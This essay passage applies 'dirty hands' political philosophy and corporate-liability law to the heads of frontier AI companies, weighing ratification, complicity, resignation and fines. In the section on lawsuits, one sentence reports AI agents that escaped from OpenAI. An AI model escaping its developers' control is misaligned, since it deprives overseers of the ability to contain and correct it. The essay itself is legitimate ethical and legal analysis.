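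An early American case shows how this can work. During hostilities with France, Congress let the navy seize ships sailing to French ports. President Adams's order also covered ships leaving those ports, and Captain George Little seized a Danish ship that had just left a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court ruled that the order couldn't make the seizure legal. The court didn't doubt Little's motives, but he had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him three years later.

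Gross says he takes Walzer's argument a step further by asking when the public may absolve the official. He also departs from Walzer, who wanted to honour and punish a person for the same act, because an official whose act the public ratifies may bear no penalty in the end. Little's damages, for example, stopped being a burden once Congress had repaid them. But Gross allows that people might think an act was necessary and still refuse to approve it, and that victims might receive compensation even after ratification. His model doesn't answer Levy's argument that someone who acts for the best isn't to blame, but it specifies who should decide, which Walzer couldn't do.

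### A company head in Gross's model

Racing may break no law, so a company head doesn't face the clear line that Gross wants officials to hesitate before crossing. The nearest substitute is a public promise, such as one not to build models above a stated level of risk. If he later thinks he must exceed that level, he can break the promise openly or rewrite it to permit what he plans to do. Gross's complaint about adapting the law applies to rewriting the promise, because the weaker rule stays in place and nobody has to admit a wrong. If Atlas Daily's account is right, Anthropic rewrote its promise.

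He would then have to disclose what he had done by publishing his estimate of the danger, his reasons for thinking that his rivals are worse, and the alternatives he rejected. Thomas Jefferson's words would suit such a disclosure. He believed that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 exceeded the government's constitutional powers, and he compared himself to a guardian who makes an unauthorised deal for a child and has to explain it when the child grows up. "I pretend to no right to bind you," the guardian says, "you may disavow me." But as Gross points out, Jefferson wrote this in a private letter. A critic can fairly object that an official who is willing to break the law may also be willing to break the duty to disclose, which would leave the public unable to judge what he did.

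The verdict is harder to arrange, because the head of Anthropic or OpenAI never stands for election. A legislature could hold hearings on his conduct and vote on whether to approve it, but none has to. Sales don't show whether the public approves of his conduct, because people buy a product for what it does for them. If nobody judges him, he keeps his job and his shares, whereas an official would still be exposed to penalties. To put him in the official's position, someone would have to set a penalty in advance that takes effect unless the public releases him from it.

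Gross lets officials act first and ask for approval afterwards because they may have no time to ask beforehand. When a British frigate attacked an American ship in 1807, Congress was in recess. Jefferson bought munitions with money that Congress hadn't approved, and when he later asked for its approval, he explained that if he had waited, he might have permanently lost the chance to buy them. AI leaders can't claim they had no time to ask, because the race has gone on for years while legislatures were in session. Amodei has asked for regulation, but that is different from asking for permission to continue. A lack of time could excuse a sudden decision, such as releasing a defensive tool during an attack, but not the race as a whole.

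Some critics fear that Gross's model would teach people to disregard the law. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1928 that "crime is contagious" when the government commits it. Gross replies that an official who openly admits breaking a rule also acknowledges that the rule matters, and that everyone understands she broke it for "this time and this time only." That reply works for rare emergencies, but an AI leader in a race would need a new verdict for every new model.

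An AI leader might prefer to say that society has already accepted the race, since it uses the products and hasn't stopped the companies. This resembles John Locke's view that people tacitly permit their rulers to act outside the law for the public good. Gross rejects that kind of consent as too easy to claim. He wants the public to explicitly approve a particular act after learning what it was.

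### Did anyone authorise the race?

A public verdict carries less weight if the public took part in the wrong. Philosophers would say that a getaway driver lacks the *standing* to condemn the robber for theft, even if everything the driver says about theft is true.

Several writers think democratic citizens are in the driver's position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Archard's argument that citizens authorise politicians to act for them and so share the dirt. Martin Hollis agrees: "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." Dennis Thompson adds that the politician acts with our consent and "on our principles." If they are right, punishing only the politician while everyone else enjoys what he achieved looks unjust and hypocritical.

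Coady doubts that citizens authorise so much. People who give someone the power to govern can still limit what he may do with it. Dirty-handed acts often break the law or the promises that won the election. Some citizens think the politician should never have done it, while others think he did nothing wrong. It is implausible that both groups have dirty hands just because they are citizens.

AI leaders have an even weaker claim to public authorisation, because nobody elected them. Their best argument is that voters chose governments that could have restrained the race and let it continue instead. But allowing the race is different from authorising it. Even a signed agreement between a government and the companies on how to race safely would show only that officials accepted the race on those terms, not that citizens had agreed to any particular danger, especially if nobody had told them how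 large it was.

Government backing for the race affects who can punish an AI leader without hypocrisy. Officials who urged the companies to go faster share responsibility for the speed and would look absurd condemning a company head for it, but legislators who tried to slow the race would not.

Opinion polls could help to test a leader's claim that the public supports him, but much depends on the wording. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still want her own country's companies to stay ahead of China's, so we can't infer from her answer about speed alone whether she accepts his claim of necessity. A question only about staying ahead leaves out the danger. Even a large majority in favour of racing couldn't consent on behalf of the minority, who face the same risk.

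Nick offers a better way to divide responsibility. She criticizes Archard and de Wijze for treating the whole public alike, and argues that citizens share responsibility to the extent that they voluntarily contribute to a decision or to the democratic process behind it. Applied to a company, her principle separates several groups that a leader might call "society."

Investors bear a large share of the responsibility for the race, because they freely choose to fund it and expect to profit from it. They may well punish a leader, but probably for losing their money. A leader who endangered everyone while making them rich would have little to fear from them.

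A customer's share of the responsibility is much smaller. Her subscription helps fund the next model, but she is buying help with her work, and her employer may have chosen the product. By using it, she can accept a risk for herself but not for her neighbours, just as an airline passenger can't consent to noise on behalf of the people under the flight path.

Citizens who neither invest nor buy may still have supported a government that encouraged the race, and so share a little of the responsibility. Those who campaigned against it share none. Coady thinks that even dissenters may have a duty to help repair the harm their country does, because they belong to it, but he distinguishes this duty from guilt. Dissenters can help with the repair and still blame the people who caused the harm.

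People in other countries have the strongest complaint. Most of them had no say in choosing the governments that let the companies race, and many may see little of the benefit, but a catastrophe would reach them too. The home country can't ratify the race for them. When Congress repaid Captain Little, it released him from the cost of what he had done, but it didn't take the damages away from the people who had won them. In the same way, Americans could decide to ask nothing further of an AI leader for themselves, and he would still owe something to people in Kenya or Brazil. (A foreign government that is racing too has no such standing, though its citizens may, especially if they never had a real vote.)

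So the charge of hypocrisy is a reason to spread the penalty more widely, but not to drop it, since a robber doesn't go free because his driver was in on the plan. Investors and officials who pushed for speed may deserve part of it too. A harder problem is that the people who are least complicit have the least power over the leader. A national legislature could hear from foreigners before reaching a verdict, but it would be under pressure to protect a successful domestic company.

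### Who punishes the punisher?

Even people with clean hands might dirty them by punishing him. They would then need punishing too, as would whoever punished them, and so on forever. Walzer left this regress unresolved. De Wijze points out that in a democracy the state punishes in everyone's name, so we would all have dirty hands all the time. He finds this implausible, because serious cases should be rare and most of the guilt should stay with the people who acted, but he says it isn't clear how to solve the problem.

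His own view that only serious punishments dirty the punisher's hands suggests a solution. Suppose that the leader's wrong calls for a penalty of 15 units, and that each punishment is a tenth as serious as the wrong it answers. The people who punish him then owe 1.5 units, the people who punish *them* owe 0.15, and so on. The series never ends, but its total is only

15 + 1.5 + 0.15 + … = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.1) ≈ 16.7 units.

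If we ignore wrongs that call for less than 1 unit of punishment, the chain of punishments stops after the second step. The total punishment would grow without limit only if punishing someone were at least as bad as what he did, and taking part of a man's fortune isn't as bad as endangering the whole world without asking.

The leader can also prevent the regress by freely accepting his punishment rather than merely undergoing it. The punishers dirty their hands only if they wrong him, and he gives up most of his complaint against them when he accepts what they impose.

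Neither reply helps if he doesn't deserve a penalty at all. But then the objection is that we would be punishing an innocent man, and that would be just as serious if the regress stopped with him. The regress alone doesn't rule out punishment. Priests have faced a similar regress for centuries, since each has to confess his own sins to another priest, and Catholics don't conclude that nobody can hear a confession.

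### Before or after the outcome?

Gross expects the public to judge an official once the crisis is over, when people can think more calmly. Waiting has that advantage, but the AI race has no agreed end, and each way it might end would make punishment difficult.

If the race ends well, people will probably forget that the leader did wrong. Walzer expected great achievements to have this effect, as Andrew Jackson's career illustrates. As a general in New Orleans in 1815, Jackson defied a judge's order and jailed the judge, who later fined him $1,000. Jackson paid the fine himself, and President Madison refused to approve his actions. Twenty-nine years later, after Jackson had served two terms as president, Congress refunded the fine with interest. An AI leader whose systems had cured cancer would have a much greater claim on people's gratitude, and everyone judging him would have survived the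 risk he took.

He could still owe the survivors something even if they were grateful to him. Eggert (2023), in *Dirty Hands Defended*, argues that even a justified wrong can leave a duty to apologize or pay compensation. Survivors could reasonably release him from that duty, but he would have had it until they did.

If the race ends in extinction, the leader and everyone who could punish him will be dead. A smaller disaster could still do far more harm than he could ever pay for. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a leader worth $20 billion takes a 10% risk of catastrophe, and other people wait for the outcome before asking him for anything.

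| Outcome | Chance | Harm to other people | What he pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | None | Nothing |
| Lesser disaster | 4% | $2 trillion | $20 billion, which is all he has |
| Extinction | 6% | Everyone dies | Nothing |

The AI leader pays nothing in 96 cases out of 100. In the other four, he loses everything he owns, which covers 1% of the damage. On average, he pays $800 million, while the lesser disasters alone cost other people $80 billion.

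The leader might answer that he is risking his own life along with everyone else's. That's true, and it is some evidence that he believes what he says about the odds. But the risk isn't a penalty, because he would face it even if he had done nothing wrong. Unlike most others who face it, he also chose it and may grow rich from it.

Waiting for the outcome before punishing is also unfair between leaders. If two leaders take the same risk with equal care and only one's system fails, an angry public would ruin that leader and celebrate the other, though both did the same thing. A reckless leader who got lucky would be treated better than either of them deserved.

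In his reply to Merleau-Ponty, Walzer denied that a good outcome absolves a ruler. He also objected that judging rulers by outcomes turns politics into a gamble, and that "the anxiety of the gambler is of no great moral interest" and does little to deter terrible crimes. An AI leader who expects success to clear him has a strong reason to gamble, particularly when failure may leave nobody to blame him.

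The outcome can still matter in two other ways. It determines how much help the victims need. A disaster may also lead investigators to documents showing that he knew the risk was higher than he said. He would then deserve a heavier penalty for what he knew and hid at the time, and he would deserve the same penalty if the documents came to light after a success.

A racing leader should therefore be penalized for imposing the risk, and the penalty should come before anyone knows how the race will end. We already treat drunk drivers this way, including those who get home safely. The penalty needn't wait until we can say whether he was right to race, because it is for going ahead without asking the people he endangered, which everyone can already know.

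The size of the penalty is harder to settle, since it should depend on how much danger the leader imposes. His own published estimate is an obvious place to start, but if a higher estimate means a higher penalty, he has a reason to publish a low one. Outside evaluators could check part of it, and a much larger penalty for deliberately understating the danger would make lying less attractive. The evaluators would have to reassess him each time he builds a more capable model, because each one adds to the danger.

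## Would resignation count as the penalty?

Setting a fitting fine would require evaluators to estimate how much danger a leader imposes, but taking away his job would not. Resignation is also a familiar penalty in politics, and Tillyris thinks losing office is the only one that would mean much to a politician.

But some people resign to answer for what they or people under them did, while others resign in protest because they won't be part of what other people are doing. Protest can take courage and end a career, but the protester is accusing others rather than himself.

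### Lord Carrington and the Falklands

On 2 April 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Within days, the London press was calling Margaret Thatcher's leading diplomats traitors, according to The Independent's *Lord Luce*. Her foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned on 5 April, along with two other ministers, Humphrey Atkins and Richard Luce.

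In *Letters to & from persons leaving the Government* (Thatcher, Atkins and colleagues), published by the Thatcher archive, Carrington wrote that much of the criticism was "unfounded," but that he thought it right to go because he had been responsible for the policy. He also expected Parliament and the country to support the government more readily with someone else at the Foreign Office. He promised the government his active support, which suggests he was not resigning in protest. Thatcher replied that she had spent the whole weekend trying to dissuade him.

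Carrington admitted more than the letter suggests, acknowledging that he had misread Argentina's intentions and failed to anticipate the attack (MercoPress, 2018). A year after the invasion, however, the official Franks inquiry found that neither he nor the Foreign Office was to blame, according to an obituary in The Independent. He therefore looks like an example of the outcome responsibility that Nick describes. Levy and Meisels object to punishing blameless people, but nobody punished Carrington, who resigned voluntarily.

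Carrington lost one of the highest offices in the government just as a war was starting, and he never sat in a British cabinet again. But in a private letter that archivists released as *Falklands* (Carrington, 2013), he told Thatcher, "I was right to go," because he would have been under constant pressure and people would have questioned his advice. He wasn't in disgrace for long, either. He became chairman of a large electrical company the next year and secretary general of NATO the year after that. MercoPress calls the resignation the best-remembered act of his career and says people often cite it as a rare example of an honourable departure.

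Carrington is an imperfect precedent for a racing leader because at worst he made a mistake, whereas a racing leader acts knowingly. His case shows how a person can answer for a decision by resigning, but not that a justified wrong requires resignation. It also helped that he could be replaced. Francis Pym took over the Foreign Office, and Britain retook the islands without Carrington.

### Departures from AI companies

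The best-known departures from AI companies were not penalties. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," as CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* reports. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic this September, also in protest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, adds that important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe.

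Hinton came closest to a confession. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This is a claim of necessity, and he called it an excuse, which in Austin's terms admits the fault. But Hinton had never run an AI company, and he resigned in order to talk rather than to accept punishment.

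No head of a frontier AI company appears to have resigned and accepted blame for the race. The most prominent recent resignation in the industry was by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes the chips AI companies depend on. He left in November 2026, and the company's announcement gave no reason, according to the Chinese business magazine article *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026). If a leader resigns without saying why, the people he endangered can't tell whether he thinks he owed them anything.

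Resigning can make the race worse. Anthropic exists because a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded a competitor. A leader who resigned from Anthropic and did the same would add another company to the race, and he might easily raise the money for it. For his resignation to count as a penalty for racing, he would also have to promise not to race somewhere else.

### Can an indispensable leader resign?

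An AI leader who resigns as a penalty for racing seems to face a dilemma. If he is needed to keep AI out of worse hands, his resignation defeats the purpose of his racing. But if a successor would do just as well, he was never needed, and it is harder for him to say that he raced out of necessity.

The dilemma conflates the claim that the company has to race with the claim that Amodei has to run it. His argument that others would build AI anyway is about companies and countries, so even if it is sound, it doesn't follow that he must run a company.

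Take the earlier example in which the total risk of catastrophe is 20% if the company stays out of the race and 18% if it races under its present leader. The effect of his resignation depends on his successor. (These figures are invented too.)

| Total risk under the successor | Reduction from the company's racing | Effect of the leader's resignation |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3 points | Risk falls by 1 point |
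| 18% | 2 points | None |
| 18.5% | 1.5 points | Risk rises by 0.5 points |
| 20% | None | Risk rises by 2 points |

With a successor at 18%, the leader can resign and still truthfully say that the company had to race, though he can no longer say that he had to be the one leading it. With a successor at 17%, he ought to resign whether or not he owes a penalty, because the successor would do the job better. With a successor at 20%, all the good the company does depends on him and would be lost if he resigned.

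The hard case is 18.5%, where he matters somewhat. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, an extra half a percentage point of risk comes to 40 million deaths on average. He wronged people by exposing them to danger, and his resignation would expose them to more of it in order to punish him. If he is as important as he thinks, his victims would be foolish to ask for it. A fine avoids this problem, since taking money from him needn't make anyone less safe.

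But he shouldn't be the one to decide how important he is, since a high estimate lets him keep his job. He may also have made himself hard to replace by choosing staff loyal to him or by never training a deputy. For a company head, the efforts at extrication that Coady asks for include preparing someone to take over. If he has had years to do this and hasn't, he can't use the lack of a successor as a reason to stay indefinitely.

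Anthropic, at least, has planned for its founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, describes how the company would elect its directors once most of the founders had left. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the seven founders who control its votes can name successors in a confidential ranking. A founder who has ranked his successors may be planning for a distant departure and still think that leaving tomorrow would be a disaster. But he has conceded that someone else could take his place as a voter, and he should be able to explain why nobody could take his place as chief executive.

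### Leaving later, or leaving halfway

A leader who thinks his company can't manage without him now could promise to resign once the danger has passed. Carrington, by contrast, left at the start of a war because the government could fight it without him.

The executive gives up little by promising to resign later, and he will probably be the one to judge when the danger is over. The promise is also hardest to enforce when he is supposed to keep it. If his company wins the race, he may control the most powerful technology in the world. Giving up that control would be a huge sacrifice, and the public might badly want him to make it, but nobody would be in a position to make him do it. If his company loses, he gives up the leadership of a firm that no longer matters much.

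A fixed resignation date avoids some of these problems. Suppose a leader announces that he will step down in two years because he has been exposing people to danger without asking them. The penalty then has a definite size, and he has time to train a successor, which should reduce the extra risk from his departure. People can also see whether he keeps his word.

The drawback is that a leader who wants to win the race himself, or who distrusts his successor, may hurry to do the dangerous work before he goes. That would increase *d*, the risk that speed adds. The date could also fall during an emergency, which would give him a plausible reason to postpone it. If he can approve the delay himself, his promise is worth no more than a safety pledge that the company can rewrite. Someone else should have to approve any delay and should watch the pace of work as the date approaches.

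He could also give up control straight away but stay on as an adviser. That option would require him to say whether the company needs his knowledge or his authority. An adviser can supply knowledge, but if the answer is his authority, because his colleagues would ignore good advice from anyone who couldn't overrule them, he is saying that the company is safe only while he has the last word. Outsiders may find that more alarming than reassuring, since he could die or change his mind.

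This arrangement is weak because the adviser may still run the company in practice. His successor may owe him the job, and the staff may still seek his approval before doing anything important. It would help if the successor had worked with outsiders and the adviser had no say in anyone's pay or promotion. The company could also publish his advice on safety, so people could see when his successor rejected it.

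The most promising of these arrangements is for the leader to step down on a fixed date and then serve for a period as an adviser, provided that someone else sets the date. The company keeps his knowledge, and the gradual change reduces the risk of replacing him. But he stays in charge for a while longer, so this arrangement suits a leader whose successor needs training better than one whose successor is ready.

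### What would he lose?

A resigning minister loses a salary and a department, but a founder can leave his job and keep most of his fortune. According to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of a Reuters report, Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives each co-founder's holding as about 240 million shares. That is about 1.4% of the company, a figure inferred from the size of another block of shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the company went public, each stake would be worth about $21 billion.

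He would need more than a thousand years of that pay to earn what his shares are worth. Even if he gave away 80% of them, as each founder has pledged, he would still have over $4 billion. The shares would also give him a financial interest in the race after he resigned, since he would grow richer whenever his old company pulled ahead.

His departure might lower the share price, and a 5% fall would cost him about $1 billion. One advantage of this penalty is that it would be larger the more important investors thought he was. But other shareholders, including employees who had no say in his decisions, would bear nearly 99% of the loss.

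A leader who believes he is steering the most important technology in history would probably miss the power more than the salary, and some founders might rather lose half their wealth than their influence over major decisions. Resignation can therefore hurt a very rich leader in a way that most fines can't. But it does so only if he gives up control, and at some companies the chief executive's job gives him only part of the control he has.

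### Who could make him go?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied enormous pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Altman's opponents quickly gave way, according to an account in 中国企业家杂志 that draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about how Altman managed the company. Within days Murati was the first to sign an open letter demanding his return, and Sutskever signed it too.

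This wasn't a punishment for racing. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, though people still dispute what happened. But it shows that the legal right to remove a leader may have little effect if the staff would leave with him. Nvidia employees showed the same loyalty. Wright (2026), in *Nvidia Employees Are Pushing for a Sam Altman 2.0*, describes an internal post that drew more than 1,600 comments, most of them reportedly in favour of bringing Huang back. Employees whose shares depend on the leader's success are also poor judges of whether he owes the public his resignation.

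OpenAI has since changed its structure. A non-profit foundation can now appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. But many people sit on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, doubts that they can easily ignore the profits.

The founders of Anthropic have more formal protection. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives a company called Founder LLC 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to outvote all ordinary shareholders combined. Amodei and six other co-founders own the LLC, and any four of them can decide how it votes (Wise, *Anthropic IPO Live*, 2026).

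Amodei could still be fired. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. Since boards normally choose chief executives, those four could presumably replace him even if every founder objected. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

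Firing Amodei also wouldn't end the founders' control. They lose it only if their number in the LLC stays below three for 90 days, so five would have to leave. If he could keep his place there after losing his job, he would still have one of seven votes on the controlling share and a say in choosing three directors. A resignation meant to take power from him would have to include leaving the LLC, and he shouldn't get to choose his replacement there.

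The trustees would also have to remove a chief executive they may want to keep, because boards usually remove leaders who have failed or misbehaved, and this board may think its leader was right to race. As a British minister, Carrington had a custom to follow, though The Independent's obituary describes it as almost extinct by 1982, and everybody understood what he was doing when he resigned over a policy he still largely defended. The trust could start such a custom by announcing that any chief executive who races must leave on a date it has set, however well he has done.

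### Resignation and the five conditions

An ordinary resignation fails most of the five conditions for accepting punishment. The leader doesn't name a wrong unless he adds a statement, and even Carrington's letter was vaguer about his own faults than about the country's humiliation. The leader usually chooses when and on what terms he leaves. The public may not learn that he left because he owed them something.

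All of that can be fixed. The leader can say plainly that he exposed people to danger without asking them, and the trust or some other outside body can set the date. It is harder to ensure that he loses something he cares about, because he may be tired of the job and glad to go. Leaving the LLC and staying out of other AI companies would make the loss more certain, but he would still be immensely rich.

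The hardest problem to solve is that people may admire a leader for resigning, and nobody can forbid them to. Carrington's resignation became the thing people most admired about him, and the first AI leader to resign over the race would probably be at least as famous for it. If all such leaders had to resign, each would get less credit for it, which is another reason to prefer a rule to a personal gesture.

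Resignation works best for a leader whose company has to race but doesn't need him in particular, because he can lose his power without making anyone less safe. For an indispensable leader, resignation is a bad penalty, and he should accept a penalty that lets him keep working.

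## Could the law make the leader pay personally?

A court could fine an indispensable leader heavily and let him return to work the next day. It would also set the amount, which he shouldn't do himself. But a court can punish him only for an offence, and building frontier AI quickly is mostly lawful. Congress has passed no law against racing to train the most powerful model.

Prosecutors could in theory charge a racing leader with reckless endangerment, a crime in many American states. Under the Model Penal Code, a draft that many states used to rewrite their criminal laws, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk. A leader whose estimates are right could reply that his risk was justifiable because it spared people a greater one. Nielsen would agree that someone who picks the lesser evil has committed no crime, so this charge fits only a leader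 who was wrong to race.

Some campaigners argue that racing is already illegal. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop five AI developers from building their most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California business law and opens with the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful, including the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled when Bot Mutiny published its account the next day. The nonprofits sued only companies and are seeking a court order to stop the work, not a fine, so no leader would pay anything even if they won.

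### Who pays under the AI laws?

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't forbid anyone to create such a risk. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a statement that the act prohibits, or departs from its own framework. A company with a lax framework can therefore race as fast as it likes, and it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

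New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had originally set these limits at $10 million and $30 million but lowered them in an amendment described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

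Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. The European Commission can fine a company that provides a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The table compares the largest fines with a year of revenue at that rate. The last column shows how much of each fine a co-founder who owns 1.4% of the company would bear as a shareholder.

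| Largest fine | Time Anthropic takes to earn it | Co-founder's share |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first RAISE violation) | 8 minutes | $14,000 |
| $3 million (later RAISE violations) | 23 minutes | $42,000 |
| About $2 billion (EU, 3% of turnover) | 11 days | $29 million |

Even the European fine would cost the co-founder little, since his shares are worth about $21 billion.

None of these laws sets a separate penalty for executives. Their definitions can cover individuals as well as companies. New York's "frontier developer" is a "person" who has trained a frontier model, which in legal usage can mean a company, and a provider in the EU can be "a natural or legal person," as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* quotes the definition. But an individual would normally have to train or market the model personally to be covered, and at Anthropic or OpenAI the company does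 that.

Most newer bills also focus on companies. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems. It has no separate penalty for the people who run those companies, and Congress hasn't passed it.

### Officers who answer for their companies

Legislators have made executives in other industries personally liable. Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that repackaged drugs, and some of its shipments were mislabelled or below strength. The jury couldn't agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had put the burden on "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger."

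Lawyers call this the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*. The Supreme Court confirmed it in 1975 in the case of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in a Baltimore warehouse and warned him. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The court held that an officer is liable if he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and didn't, unless he was powerless to do so. Park's fine was $250, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. In 2015 a judge sentenced Jack and Peter DeCoster, who ran an egg company, to three months in prison each after its eggs gave thousands of people salmonella.

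Frankfurter's phrase describes the head of an AI company well, but the doctrine only helps prosecutors decide who should answer for an offence. Congress had already made it a crime to ship bad drugs and contaminated food, but it hasn't made building dangerous AI a crime. If it did, a racing leader would have a weaker defence than Dotterweich, because he knows what his company is doing. He would also find it hard to call himself powerless, because he could stop a training run tomorrow. His objection is that stopping would make things worse.

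Britain adopted a different system for banks after the financial crisis. Since 2016 each senior manager has had a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can fine a manager who doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in his area. They can also fine managers for their own misconduct, as they did in 2018, when Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, was fined £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. He kept his job. This kind of penalty suits a leader whose company can't spare him.

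Parliament also made it a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years, for a senior banker to take a decision that he knows may cause his bank to fail. Prosecutors have to show that his conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect, and that the bank did fail. Requiring proof that the harm has happened would make a poor law for AI, since prosecutors might have to wait for a catastrophe.

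Under the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, when the regulator, Ofcom, demands information from an internet company, it can make the company name a senior manager who is responsible for the answer. If the company doesn't comply, the manager commits a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, unless he took all reasonable steps to make it comply. An AI regulator could use the same method to get a leader's honest estimate of the danger, which outsiders need before they can set a fitting penalty.

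A legislature could go further and require a licence for every model above a certain level of risk, with a personal fine for any executive who builds one without permission. That would probably improve the race, but it wouldn't do quite what Walzer wanted, because the licence would remove some of the wrong instead of punishing it. A leader with a licence would owe no fine, and people would have less reason to complain that nobody asked them, at least in the country that issued it.

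### Who ends up paying?

Even if a court fined a leader personally, his company might *indemnify* him, which means paying his legal costs, settlements or fines. Delaware, where OpenAI's main commercial company and Anthropic are incorporated, allows this when outsiders sue an officer, provided that he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. In a criminal case, he must also have had no good reason to think that he was breaking the law.

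A sincere leader meets the good-faith condition more easily than a cynical one. So a company can most safely reimburse the leader Walzer most wanted to see punished, the one who did wrong for good reasons. Suppose a court fines an Anthropic co-founder $10 million and the company reimburses him. With 1.4% of the shares, he would bear about $140,000 of the cost, and other shareholders would bear the rest.

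Companies also buy liability insurance for their directors and officers. It can cover them even where the company isn't allowed to, such as when shareholders win damages on the company's behalf. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, but most lawsuits settle before then. Some states also don't let anyone insure against fines. In *Outside Director Liability*, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. Outside directors don't manage the company, so a chief executive probably runs a greater risk, but the low number shows how well these protections work.

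An *exculpation clause* in a company's charter frees directors from paying damages to shareholders for careless decisions. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies extend much of this protection to senior officers. The clause doesn't cover disloyalty, bad faith, or claims by strangers whom the company injures. It therefore matters less to a racing leader than indemnification does, since the people he endangers are mostly strangers.

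Indemnification and insurance violate the condition that nobody should pay the leader back. Britain's financial regulator forbids banks to pay the fines it imposes on their staff. It also forbids insurance against those fines, though insurers may cover the cost of a defence. American plaintiffs have occasionally obtained the same result through negotiation. After the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in an accounting fraud, the main investor suing its former directors insisted that they contribute their own money, and in 2005 they agreed to pay more than $20 million.

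Without waiting for such a rule, a leader could sign a binding promise to refuse indemnification for any personal penalty connected with the race. The company could still reasonably pay his lawyers, because otherwise anyone with a grudge could ruin him with a weak lawsuit.

### The suits against Sam Altman

State attorneys general have been more willing than legislators to pursue a leader personally. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses them of misleading people about the safety of ChatGPT and blames the harm on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race." The suit makes ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026).

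A company's debts are normally its own, so naming its chief executive in a lawsuit isn't enough to make him liable. But an officer can be held liable for a wrong he personally takes part in, so Uthmeier alleges that Altman directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies and chose which features to release. Florida's consumer law allows a penalty against a person or a company of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including violations the defendant should have known were unfair. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Uthmeier says that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum would be $10 billion.

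The case against OpenAI spent the summer in federal court while Florida tried to have it returned to state court (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). A judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a university shooting. The Florida Attorney General said in June that the investigation was continuing.

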